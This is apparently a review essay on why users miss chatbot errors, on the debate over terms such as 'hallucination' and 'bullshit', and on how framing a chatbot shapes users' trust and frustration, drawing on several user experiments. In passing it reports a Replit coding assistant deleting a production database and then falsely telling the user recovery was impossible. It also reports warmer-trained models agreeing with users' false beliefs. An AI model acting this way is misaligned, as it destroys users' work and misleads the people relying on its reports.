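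The researchers also varied whether participants could check the answer. One group could not, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, so the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those with the choice clicked. Some of them may have been suspicious already, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was, but this cannot explain an effect among people who had to click.

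In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin ran an experiment with a difficult quiz and found that people were less susceptible to an AI's hallucinations when it was polite. A courteous reply may leave the user more room to disagree than a chatty one.

### What the model's own probabilities reveal

Users might miss errors because nobody could have spotted them. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by comparing users' judgements with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice items on subjects such as science, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, or short trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions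 on which the models' confidence ranged from near guessing to near certainty, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

To measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, we can take one of each at random and check whether they rated the right one higher. Someone guessing would do so 50% of the time. The participants did so about 59% or 60% of the time, whichever model they were judging. The model's own probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time.

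So the models' calculations contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the user. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. All three models are now old, and today's would answer many more of these questions correctly. But a higher score does not by itself make the remaining errors easier to tell from correct answers.

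A second experiment, with 179 other people, used the explanations in which the model sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. It also varied their length, from a bare statement of about nine words to an explanation of up to about 115. People were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure", which suggests that honest wording would help them. But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate on random pairs was 54% for long explanations and 57% for bare statements.

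A long explanation is better evidence of knowledge when it comes from a person than when it comes from a language model. A colleague who can talk for five minutes about a paper's methods and results has almost certainly read it, since making that up on the spot would be hard. A language model can produce five paragraphs as easily as one about a paper it has no record of.

The participants could not rely on their own knowledge either. When they answered the multiple-choice questions with the model's help, they chose its answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Overruling the model therefore made them slightly less accurate, although specialists would surely have done better.

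### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how the availability of an AI answer affects whether people leave a question unanswered. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen the questions to make it fail, and it was wrong almost every time.

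In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment with 843 people, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing for declining. They were reminded of this at every question. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined, with the wrong answers calculated from the other two figures.

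| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The share of right answers fell from about 28% without the AI to 11% with it. If people had followed the AI only when they had no idea, the share would have stayed at about 28%, so some participants must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for a wrong one. Across the experiments, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

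Participants who stood to lose money did a little better. They asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were right, but they still did badly. At the rates in the table, people with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions and people without it about 3 cents, while anyone who declined every question would lose nothing.

Participants' confidence rose as their accuracy fell. In the one experiment that measured it, people without AI rated their confidence in their answers at about 30 out of 100, and people with AI at about 76. With money at stake, the figures were 38 and 74. Even when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, the share of questions participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

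Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with research on advice in general, where people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone who has already guessed a person's weight has an estimate to defend, whereas many of these participants had no idea what colour the turtle in *Momo* was. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers how much people feel they need to know before they reply. A language model that always answers could in this way lead its users to do the same. Nahar and colleagues found that users prefer even a false answer to a refusal.

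The experiments show how people react to a wrong answer but don't measure how often they will get one. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often got these film questions right, though all the newer models the researchers tried failed the question about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The experiments also did not test whether people would be as quick to stop saying "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right. They might be even quicker, and with better reason. Nor did the researchers test the same wrong answers coming from a person, so a confident friend might have done just as much damage.

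### Errors found late

An error does little harm if the user catches it immediately. Illingworth lost a few minutes to the 27% figure. If another researcher had quoted it in a grant application, they would have had to rewrite the argument that rested on it, and perhaps send the funder an embarrassing letter. The harm grows with the time between the answer and the discovery, because people keep building on what they believe. Fluent writing can delay the discovery, though it does not cause the error.

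Discovering the error late may also change how users see the original answer. The assured tone that first seemed like a sign of knowledge can then look like pretence. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, argues that fluent falsehoods can leave readers with the impression "I am being deceived", even though the effect comes from how developers train models and from readers' own habits, such as relying too heavily on automation. This would help explain why "lie" was among the characteristic words in one group of the app reviews that Massenon and colleagues analysed. Similarly, Tenney and colleagues found that witnesses lost more credibility when they were sure and wrong than when they were unsure and wrong.

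If this is right, the features that make a false answer hard to spot also make it more frustrating in the end. The experiments described here support only the claim that these features make the answer hard to spot. Marcoccia and colleagues recorded answers and confidence, Steyvers and colleagues recorded estimates of accuracy, and Liao and Sundar measured trust and credibility. None of them set out to measure how annoyed people were when they learned the truth, or whether they would have minded less if they had learned it sooner. Vidotto makes an argument but does not test it.

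This explanation also applies to people. If a fluent colleague invented a figure and you found out after submitting the grant application, it would cause at least as much bad feeling. Late discovery can make chatbots more frustrating than people only if their errors stay hidden more often or for longer. That seems likely, since chatbots give few of the usual signs that an answer may be wrong, but these experiments did not compare chatbots with people.

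## Is it accurate to describe a language model as if it were a person?

A user who finds out late that an answer was false may say that the chatbot lied. That word implies that the model knew the truth and wanted to hide it. Milder descriptions, such as saying that a chatbot knows, thinks or made up something, also treat the model as a person. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could really have beliefs and wishes. A separate question is whether talking as if it had them helps people predict its answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separated these questions half a century before ChatGPT, using the example of a chess computer.

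### Three explanations of one false answer

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three "stances", or strategies for explaining and predicting what something will do. All three can explain Claude's claim that a paper about poetry workshops proved a 27% boost to memory.

From the physical stance, we explain or predict what a thing does from its physical state and the laws of nature. With unlimited time, somebody could trace the electrical signals that produced "27%" through the chips that ran Claude. The explanation would be complete but useless to Illingworth. Dennett thought people mostly need this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will not answer, and as far as anyone knows, nothing had broken down when Claude wrote its summary.

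From the design stance, we assume that a thing works as designed, as when we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. A language model continues text plausibly, and its training did little to make it stop when it lacked the facts. Summaries of research papers usually report a finding, often with a number, so this one did too. The design stance can't explain why the number was 27 and not 31, but it leads us to expect more made-up findings about obscure papers than famous ones, and perhaps a different number on another try.

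When we take the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We suppose it has certain information and goals, then work out what it would sensibly do. Dennett argued that this was the best way to play against the strongest chess computers of the time, because even their designers could no longer predict their moves from the program. We would say that Claude had not read the paper, wanted to help, and thought a finding with a number would satisfy the person asking.

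The prediction depends heavily on which goal we attribute to the model. We would expect Claude to admit that it did not know what the paper found if it wanted to tell the truth, but to invent a statistic if it wanted to give an answer that looked right. Dennett observes that when people surprise us, we first revise our view of what they knew or wanted, and only later doubt that they are rational. Users who do the same with a chatbot may decide that it knew the truth and wanted to mislead them, and so call a confabulation a lie.

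Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the chess computer "really" had beliefs. He wrote that choosing a stance "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong", and people can switch stances whenever it suits them. A chatbot user might take the intentional stance when rewording a request the chatbot has misunderstood, and the design stance when deciding whether to believe a statistic.

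### Why human terms often work

Even critics of describing language models in human terms use those terms. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns against taking them literally but accepts them as shorthand. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the phone to get it right next time.

One of the graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed pleaded with a model to stop repeating its errors. This was more reasonable than pleading with a watch, because the wording of a request can change a chatbot's answer. Shanahan mentions that language models did better on reasoning tasks when users told them to "think step by step".

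Describing language models in human terms often works because they learn from human writing. As Shanahan explains, a model captures patterns in text from a huge number of people, so its most likely answer to a problem has the general form of a human answer. Models can also acquire human failings. When Oxford researchers trained language models to be warmer, the models agreed more often with users' false beliefs, as a person trying to be kind might. Someone who thought of those models as tactful people would have predicted this error better than someone who thought of them as databases.

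The likeness is especially strong in conversation. Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, review research in which recent models match or outdo people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy. They add that the models have no true empathy or social understanding. But in an article republished by Stuff (2025), they object to simply telling people not to anthropomorphise chatbots, because chatbots do display humanlike qualities. Someone who finds a chatbot's reply sympathetic has noticed something about the reply, unlike someone who imagines that a toaster has moods.

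Human comparisons have also helped researchers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, credit these comparisons with helping to inspire step-by-step prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. However, they cite evidence that examples made of random tokens can improve performance as much as worked reasoning does. If so, comparing a model to a student helped researchers find a good technique without fully explaining why it works. They recommend keeping human comparisons but using other comparisons too.

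They also measured how common such language has become in research. Their method hides the words "language model" (or "system" or "network") in a sentence and has another model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") / probability of "it"]

A score above zero means that a human pronoun fits the sentence better than "it" does. If "he" and "she" together had a probability of 0.3 and "it" had 0.2, the sentence would count as humanlike. Among computer science abstracts that mentioned language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Because a single sentence is enough, this doesn't mean that half of the researchers think of models as people. But the people who know most about how these systems work evidently find human terms hard to avoid.

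### Where the comparison with a person breaks down

Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Alice then asks BOT, an imaginary chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer without the "I think". Bob understands that Alice asked him a question and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could check it on a map. The language model in a simple chatbot like BOT only continues the text, and the chatbot has no such understanding and no way to check its answer.

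In Shanahan's account, the difference between fact and fiction plays no part in how a language model produces an answer. The model uses the same process to complete a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" and one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire".

That account describes a simpler system than the chatbots people use now. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the original argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and did not claim that a machine could never have beliefs. The word naturally applies to creatures that find things out and then change what they do. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, which a simple chatbot cannot do. The word becomes more appropriate as developers enable chatbots to see images, retrieve web pages, run code or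 control a robot. Many chatbots can now do the first three, so it is more reasonable to say that a chatbot "found out" something after opening a paper than after answering from its training alone.

Even a chatbot that can look things up has no personal stake in being right. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions always create commitments. If a colleague says poetry boosts memory by 27%, listeners may ask for the evidence and hold the colleague to the claim. A chatbot's sentence looks like an assertion but leaves what Löhr calls a "speech act responsibility gap".

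Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. A chatbot produces the same words because people write them in such situations, and there are reasons to doubt that it can apologise at all. A user who hears "I'm sorry, I'll be more careful" from a colleague can expect some effort to follow, but the same sentence from a chatbot is weak evidence that its next answer will be more accurate.

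Asking a chatbot why it made a mistake can be just as unhelpful. Briefly's *Why You Can't Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* describes a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database, then wrongly told the user that restoring the earlier version was impossible. The article argues that users ask such questions because they mistake the system for an individual who can explain itself. People can also be wrong about why they acted. Gazzaniga's patients confidently explained actions whose real causes they did not know. But people can usually remember what they did, such as whether they opened a file.

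A model also has a different mix of abilities from a person. Shanahan notes that a model draws on the writing of a whole population, so it is unlike an average individual and can be both more and less capable than one. This helps explain why ChatGPT could get easy mathematics problems wrong about as often as hard ones in Dreyfuss and Raux's tests.

Human terms can also draw attention away from the company behind the chatbot. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* argues that the word makes a predictable fault of the technology sound like a charming human quirk, and so excuses developers. The developer decided how to train the chatbot, whether to reward it for guessing and whether to release it. People can still predict the chatbot's behaviour reasonably well by taking the intentional stance, but the stance becomes misleading when they use it to decide who is responsible.

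*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a middle course, proposed by Shanahan and others, that treats a chatbot's conversation as role play. On this view, Claude was playing a helpful assistant who had read the paper. An actor who plays a doctor can sound convincing about a disease without having studied medicine, and audiences don't call this lying. The comparison makes confident errors easy to understand and leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. One practical drawback is that an actor's audience knows the doctor is fictional, while a chatbot's user usually wants real information.

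### The argument over what to call a false answer

These general arguments also apply to the word "hallucination". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that people should call chatbots' falsehoods "bullshit" instead. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his eyesight, which normally tells him about the world, has failed him. They argue that a chatbot never tries to represent the world. It produces humanlike text, so it is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense even when the text is true.

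The article gives three reasons why the word matters. A misleading term makes it harder for the public to understand the technology. A term from human psychology encourages people to treat chatbots as human. And if people attribute agency to a program, they may stop blaming its programmers or the people who use it carelessly. The article argues for these effects but doesn't test them.

Calling a chatbot's false answers "bullshit" may not direct blame where those who use the word want it. When a person bullshits, we hold that person responsible, so users might blame the chatbot. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), Bergstrom and Ogbunu attribute the intent to the chatbot's creators instead. They argue that an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care that its output is true. This definition directs blame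 at the company, but whether that is fair depends on how much care the particular company took.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the terms "hallucination", "bullshit" and "confabulation". They start from a theory of metaphor in which we use something familiar to understand something less familiar. When people say they are "a little rusty today", for example, they use what they know about machines to describe their minds. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because their parts do not correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

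Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" is a poor term for a chatbot's false answers for three reasons. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are, nothing suggests that chatbots have conscious perceptions, and hallucination is a fault in perceiving, whereas a chatbot's false answer is a fault in producing language. OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report on GPT-4 that the term might mislead people about how the model learns, but kept using it. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" sounds better than "mistake".

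Pantsar and Fabry argue that "confabulation" is also unclear, because psychologists apply it to healthy people as well as patients. They consider a narrower sense, in which a person seems to remember an event that never happened to them, but object that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

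Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead listeners about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, where the speaker has no such intention. They think chatbots produce at least the soft kind. Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit implies a speaker with an agenda, and that ChatGPT has none. They would rather call the answers "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong", and ask what anyone loses by doing so.

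Users would lose useful information if every chatbot error got the same label. A miscounted letter and an invented reference are both "wrong", but they arise differently and call for different checks. Routledge, in the Times Higher Education article *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, therefore asks for memorable terms for specific faults instead of a blanket moral judgement. Pantsar and Fabry set a very high standard for metaphors, but a metaphor can be informative without matching in every respect. Listeners who hear a mind described as "rusty" expect a slow start, even though a mind contains no iron. Similarly, "confabulation" conveys that a chatbot fills gaps with plausible falsehoods, even though it has no childhood memories. The difference between chatbots and people does matter if the word persuades users that the chatbot sincerely believes what it says.

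Pantsar and Fabry are more convincing when they warn that some people may not realise these words are metaphors. Almost everyone understands that a thermostat does not literally want the room to be warm, but this way of speaking is easier to take literally when it describes a system that converses fluently and apologises.

### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

In *Output first*, Wyatt tries to keep the word "bullshit" without attributing any attitude to the model. The idea builds on a 2025 objection to Hicks and colleagues by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who argued that if bullshit means indifference to truth and a chatbot is always indifferent, then everything it produces is bullshit, including its correct answers. They also point out that developers train many models to be correct, so calling those models wholly indifferent to truth is misleading.

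In one of Wyatt's examples, ChatGPT lists five recent philosophy articles, none of which exists. In another, Claude reviews a draft article and finds real flaws that its writer had missed. Most people would call the first answer bullshit but not the second. Wyatt therefore proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims.

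The definition also covers bullshit that has some connection with the truth. Wyatt borrows an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a tourist in Nice orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and receives sardines in oil. The name loosely describes the dish, but it does not help the tourist decide what to eat.

Wyatt's definition avoids the dispute about what goes on inside the model, and it fits the 27% well, since the figure was no use to anyone who wanted to know what the paper found. But it groups together errors that people normally treat differently. If a careful colleague misreads a table and passes on a useless figure, that counts as bullshit, though few people would call it that. Conversely, if DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Adam Kalai's birthday correctly, its answer would not have counted as bullshit, but nobody would have had better reason to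 believe it.

Wyatt deals with part of this problem by defining bullshitting separately, as using a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A chatbot could then be bullshitting about obscure birthdays but not about capital cities. This is closer to what users need to know, because they have to decide whether to trust an answer before they can tell whether it is good.

Dennett's approach suggests judging each word by what it leads a user to expect.

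| Word | What a user might expect | Where the expectation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model has the right answer and is hiding it | It often has no better answer to give |
| Hallucination | A rare lapse in a source that normally sees the world correctly | The same process produces its true and false answers |
| Confabulation | Plausible falsehoods where knowledge is missing | Some errors, such as miscounted letters, have other causes |
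| Bullshit | Any answer might be a guess | Some models decline most questions they cannot answer |
| Wrong answer | Nothing about the next answer | It makes no prediction that could fail |

By this test, "confabulation" is the most useful word for an invented fact, because it suggests where to look for other invented facts. "Bullshit" is a better warning about a model that often guesses when it lacks the answer, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, than about one that usually declines to answer, such as Gemini 4 Argon.

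### "People make things up too"

People who defend chatbots often reply that humans also say false things with confidence. Their argument is roughly that everyone relies on doctors, teachers and colleagues who are sometimes wrong, and nobody concludes that asking people is pointless, so a chatbot's false answers do not show that asking a chatbot is pointless either.

In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people and language models make errors for different reasons. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. A language model has no ego or financial interest that would lead it to lie. According to Marcus, it errs because it cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check its own work. He adds that AI does not aim to recreate human failings, so pointing out that people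 also make errors does not fix the machine's.

The first argument is a sound reply to anyone who demands perfection. If a colleague would be wrong just as often as a chatbot, the chatbot's mistakes alone are no reason to prefer the colleague. The argument also corrects the belief that a working machine never gives a false answer. But it only addresses how often each source is wrong, and a user also needs to know which answers are wrong.

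Suppose a colleague and a chatbot each answer 100 questions and get ten wrong. The colleague sounds unsure about six of the ten, so the listener checks those and is misled four times. The chatbot sounds equally sure of every answer, so a user who checks only answers that sound doubtful is misled ten times. Marcus is right that errors with different causes need different precautions, even when they are equally common.

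Parts of Marcus's explanation are too strong, however. Some chatbots search the web and compare their answers with what they find, so it is wrong to say that language models never check facts. It is also not quite right that models carry no information about what is true, since Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' own probabilities partly separate right answers from wrong ones.

Saying "people make things up too" can also imply that humans work like language models. *LLMorphism* (2026) uses its title as the name for this mistake. A colleague and a chatbot may invent a paper's finding in identical sentences, but it does not follow that the colleague's mind works by predicting the next word. The colleague might have been trying to avoid embarrassment, and could have read the paper instead.

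### Interfaces that look less like a conversation

Words are only one reason people think of chatbots as human. Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that the interface also encourages the comparison. Users take turns with a chatbot as they do when texting friends. Blinking dots make computation look like thinking, and text appears gradually, as if somebody were speaking. When the researchers looked at Claude in January 2026, the notice that it was an AI and could make mistakes was in the smallest type on the screen.

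They propose treating human likeness as something designers can reduce or increase. One end of their range is "anti-anthropomorphism", which draws attention to the machinery. An interface might resemble a fire or a generator and show how much energy an answer uses, or resemble a data centre and show how the system is analysing the user. One existing project puts a language model inside a boombox that chooses music to suit a person's dancing, so that people treat it as an object. Another puts one inside a toy parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, as a reminder that its speech is imitation.

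"Hyper-anthropomorphism", at the other end, exaggerates human features until they become uncomfortable. Eyecam, for instance, is a webcam shaped like a fleshy, blinking human eye, which makes it hard for users to forget that they are on camera. Another example, imagined by So and colleagues, is a chatbot in the role of a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, which would make its usual compliments seem hollow.

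Not all of these designs would help with false answers. A flame that shows energy use doesn't help the user judge whether a paper exists. The parrot is a better warning about invented references, but it would not lead anyone to expect that a language model could find real flaws in a philosophy article. The general principles proposed by So and colleagues are more relevant. They want interfaces to signal uncertainty and likely failures, and to make the differences between models and people as obvious as the similarities. They accept that this may make chatbots less convenient, but think the inconvenience could encourage more critical thinking. They have not yet tested the designs on users, and suggest measuring whether the designs make people less likely to rely on chatbots when they shouldn't.

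## Does treating the model as a fallible person reduce frustration?

Some experienced chatbot users recommend treating a chatbot as a fallible person, whether or not that description is accurate. The best known is Ethan Mollick, who co-directs the Generative AI Lab at the Wharton business school and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing. His post *On-boarding your AI Intern* describes students who give up on ChatGPT after seeing one invented citation or quotation. Mollick responds that ChatGPT is "not an infallible machine, but a weirdly flawed entity", and that users should treat its errors as they would a person's, by pointing out the mistake, asking for something better and seeing whether more information helps.

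Mollick went further in March 2024, when One Useful Thing's *On the necessity of a sin* suggested that some of AI's risks might be lower if chatbots had more obviously fake personalities. People are not used to computers making errors, but they know not to fully trust "Sydney", a stressed-out intern, however useful Sydney is. By November, Mollick had dropped the intern comparison. One Useful Thing's *Getting started with AI* says that it led people to use AI too narrowly, and that the newest models were probably better than any intern anyway. The article instead compares AI to a new coworker with endless patience, no memory of earlier conversations, glowing references and unclear abilities.

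The programmer Simon Willison also recommends comparing an LLM to a person, but not when judging its mistakes. In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, Willison (2025) thinks of an LLM as an "over-confident pair programming assistant", a colleague at the same screen who works very fast and makes both subtle and huge mistakes. People would immediately stop trusting a human colleague who invented a software library, but Willison thinks they should not write off an LLM for doing so.

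Mollick wants users to react to a chatbot's error as they would to a person's, because people make allowances for one another. Willison wants users to avoid this, because there are some errors that people don't excuse in one another. Each is probably right about different errors, since people tend to forgive a colleague's honest mistake, but an invented software library looks like a bluff.

### Lower expectations or a more human machine?

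The advice asks users both to expect less accuracy and to see the chatbot as more human. These don't have to go together. Most people expect very little of a cheap weather app without thinking of it as a person, and they expect a great deal of a surgeon. If a user becomes less frustrated after following the advice, either change could be responsible, and one could be helping while the other does harm.

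There are also two theories of how expectations affect people's opinion of something they have used. According to assimilation theory, people see roughly what they expect to see, so high expectations raise their ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge by the gap between what they expected and what they got, so high expectations lower their ratings. In simplified form, both theories can be written as

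rating = experience + *k* × (expectation − experience)

where "experience" is the score somebody would give with no expectations at all. Assimilation makes *k* positive, and contrast makes it negative. Suppose a chatbot's help deserves 6 out of 10 and the user expected 9. If *k* is 0.3, the user rates it 6.9, and if *k* is −0.3, the user rates it 5.1. (The numbers are invented.) For a user who expected only 3, the two ratings swap places. Telling people to expect a flawed assistant should therefore please them if contrast theory is right, and make them think worse of the same help if assimilation theory is right.

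Earlier research had found some support for both. People rated an interactive system more highly if they had just read a good review of it, as assimilation theory predicts. But Amazon Alexa users who came across its hidden jokes started to expect more of it and were then disappointed by its limits.

### A travel agent described as a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two theories by changing only how they described a chatbot. In their first experiment, 140 Americans planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris with what they thought was a chatbot. One of five customer-support workers actually typed the replies, using a database of flights and hotels. If asked about something outside the database, the worker said they did not have that information.

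Before the chat, most participants read that the bot was modelled after a character, while a control group read no description. A "trained professional travel assistant" suggested competence and warmth, and a "shrewd travel executive" suggested competence without much warmth. A toddler suggested warmth without competence, and an "inexperienced teenager" suggested neither. The workers did not know which description a participant had read, and the wording of the chats did not differ significantly between the groups.

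The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which 80 other people read a description but never used the bot.

| | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it or help it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
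| Interest in trying it, from the description alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who expected less gave higher ratings for the same service, as contrast theory predicts. How competent the description made the bot sound accounted for about 6% of the variation in usability ratings, 12% of the variation in willingness to keep using the bot and 19% of the variation in willingness to cooperate. These gaps are roughly 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are medium to large by the usual standards of psychology.

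People who expected the bot to be warm, by contrast, were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85) and chatted with it for about four minutes longer. Expecting warmth made no clear difference to usability ratings or to willingness to keep using the bot. Khadpe and colleagues see this as partial support for assimilation theory.

The usability score is this experiment's closest measure of frustration. It averages the answers to four questions. One asked whether using the system was frustrating, and the others asked whether it was easy to use, whether it met the participant's requirements and whether correcting things took too much time.

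However, few of these participants can have been very frustrated. Even in the high-competence group, the average usability rating rose from 3.10 before the chat to 3.58 after it. On average the bot exceeded expectations in both groups, by more when people had expected a toddler or a teenager, so the experiment can't show how people react when a chatbot disappoints them. The workers also admitted when they didn't know something instead of making up an answer.

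In a follow-up with another 120 people, most first read one of five descriptions of the bot, ranging from a toddler to a trained professional. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The only statistically significant differences were between the toddler and each of those other three. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

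The intern or new coworker in Mollick's advice is much more like a recent graduate than a toddler. People who had read no description also placed the bot at about the level of a recent graduate after using it. If the pattern holds for chatbots, users may have to expect absurdly little before their ratings rise much. Some of the goodwill may also have come from the humor of a toddler who can book a flight.

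Companies have little reason to advertise a chatbot as being like a toddler, because people who had only read the descriptions were about twice as interested in trying a system described as competent. They also expected to be more cooperative with it, on a measure that included tolerating its errors (2.80 against 1.58). After people used the chatbot, however, those who had expected it to be competent were less cooperative than those who had expected less of it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a company could attract users with a competent character and then lower their expectations as soon as the chat begins.

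### Would it work with today's chatbots?

The travel experiments took place before chatbots built on LLMs reached the public. They remain relevant in one respect, because they used a human typist, who was far more fluent than the chatbots of 2020 and so more like today's. But people now have firmer ideas about what a chatbot is, and a one-line description may change those ideas less.

More recent evidence suggests assimilation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which had participants rate a chatbot's usefulness, ease of use and intelligence before and after working with it, concludes that user ratings reflect expectations more than performance. If so, telling people to expect a flawed assistant could lower their opinion of good answers as well as bad ones.

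The kind of task might explain the difference. Khadpe and colleagues' participants could see whether they had found a suitable hotel and two flights, so they could compare the result with their expectations. Somebody who asks an LLM to summarise a paper often cannot tell how good the summary is, and may judge it by what they expected. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but if it is right, users would start to contrast the chatbot's performance with their expectations once they discovered that an answer was false. Low expectations would then make the error less frustrating, but before that they would mostly make the chatbot seem worse.

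### Machines, tools and companions

The travel experiments varied what kind of character people expected, but all four characters were human. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a humanlike description of LLMs with less humanlike ones. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. The middle part presented LLMs as machines with inner workings, as tools for particular tasks, or as companions with intentions of their own. The researchers based these three versions partly on Dennett's stances.

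Participants then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 in the other groups to 2.76. It raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering things, from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings for emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15. It did not change ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, which almost everyone denied that LLMs have. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned.

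Yet people who had watched the companion video trusted what LLMs produce less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). The other two groups fell in between. People who saw LLMs more as companions therefore tended to believe that LLMs know more but to trust their answers less, possibly because people expect a companion to have opinions and moods, whereas they just expect a tool to work.

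People who had watched the machine video felt more positively about LLMs than people who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48) and were more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). A short mechanical explanation can apparently improve people's attitude to LLMs without any appeal to human failings. But none of these participants had just been given a false answer, so the result doesn't show whether the explanation would reduce frustration at one.

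In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each participant answered eight obscure two-choice factual questions, reading a response from an AI system called Theta before each answer. The researchers had prepared these responses with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently of that, half of its responses contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is completely banned.

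The companion video again raised belief in LLMs' mental capacities, but the videos made no clear difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. They did so between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. The consistency of the response mattered more, with people agreeing with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. The drop was steeper for people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

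Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of an LLM as a machine may help people stay alert. This is plausible, since people often let a contradiction pass in conversation, perhaps assuming that the speaker meant something sensible. But the effect is modest, and rejecting contradictory responses would not by itself have improved anyone's score in this experiment, because they were right as often as consistent ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is presumably a better sign that something is wrong.

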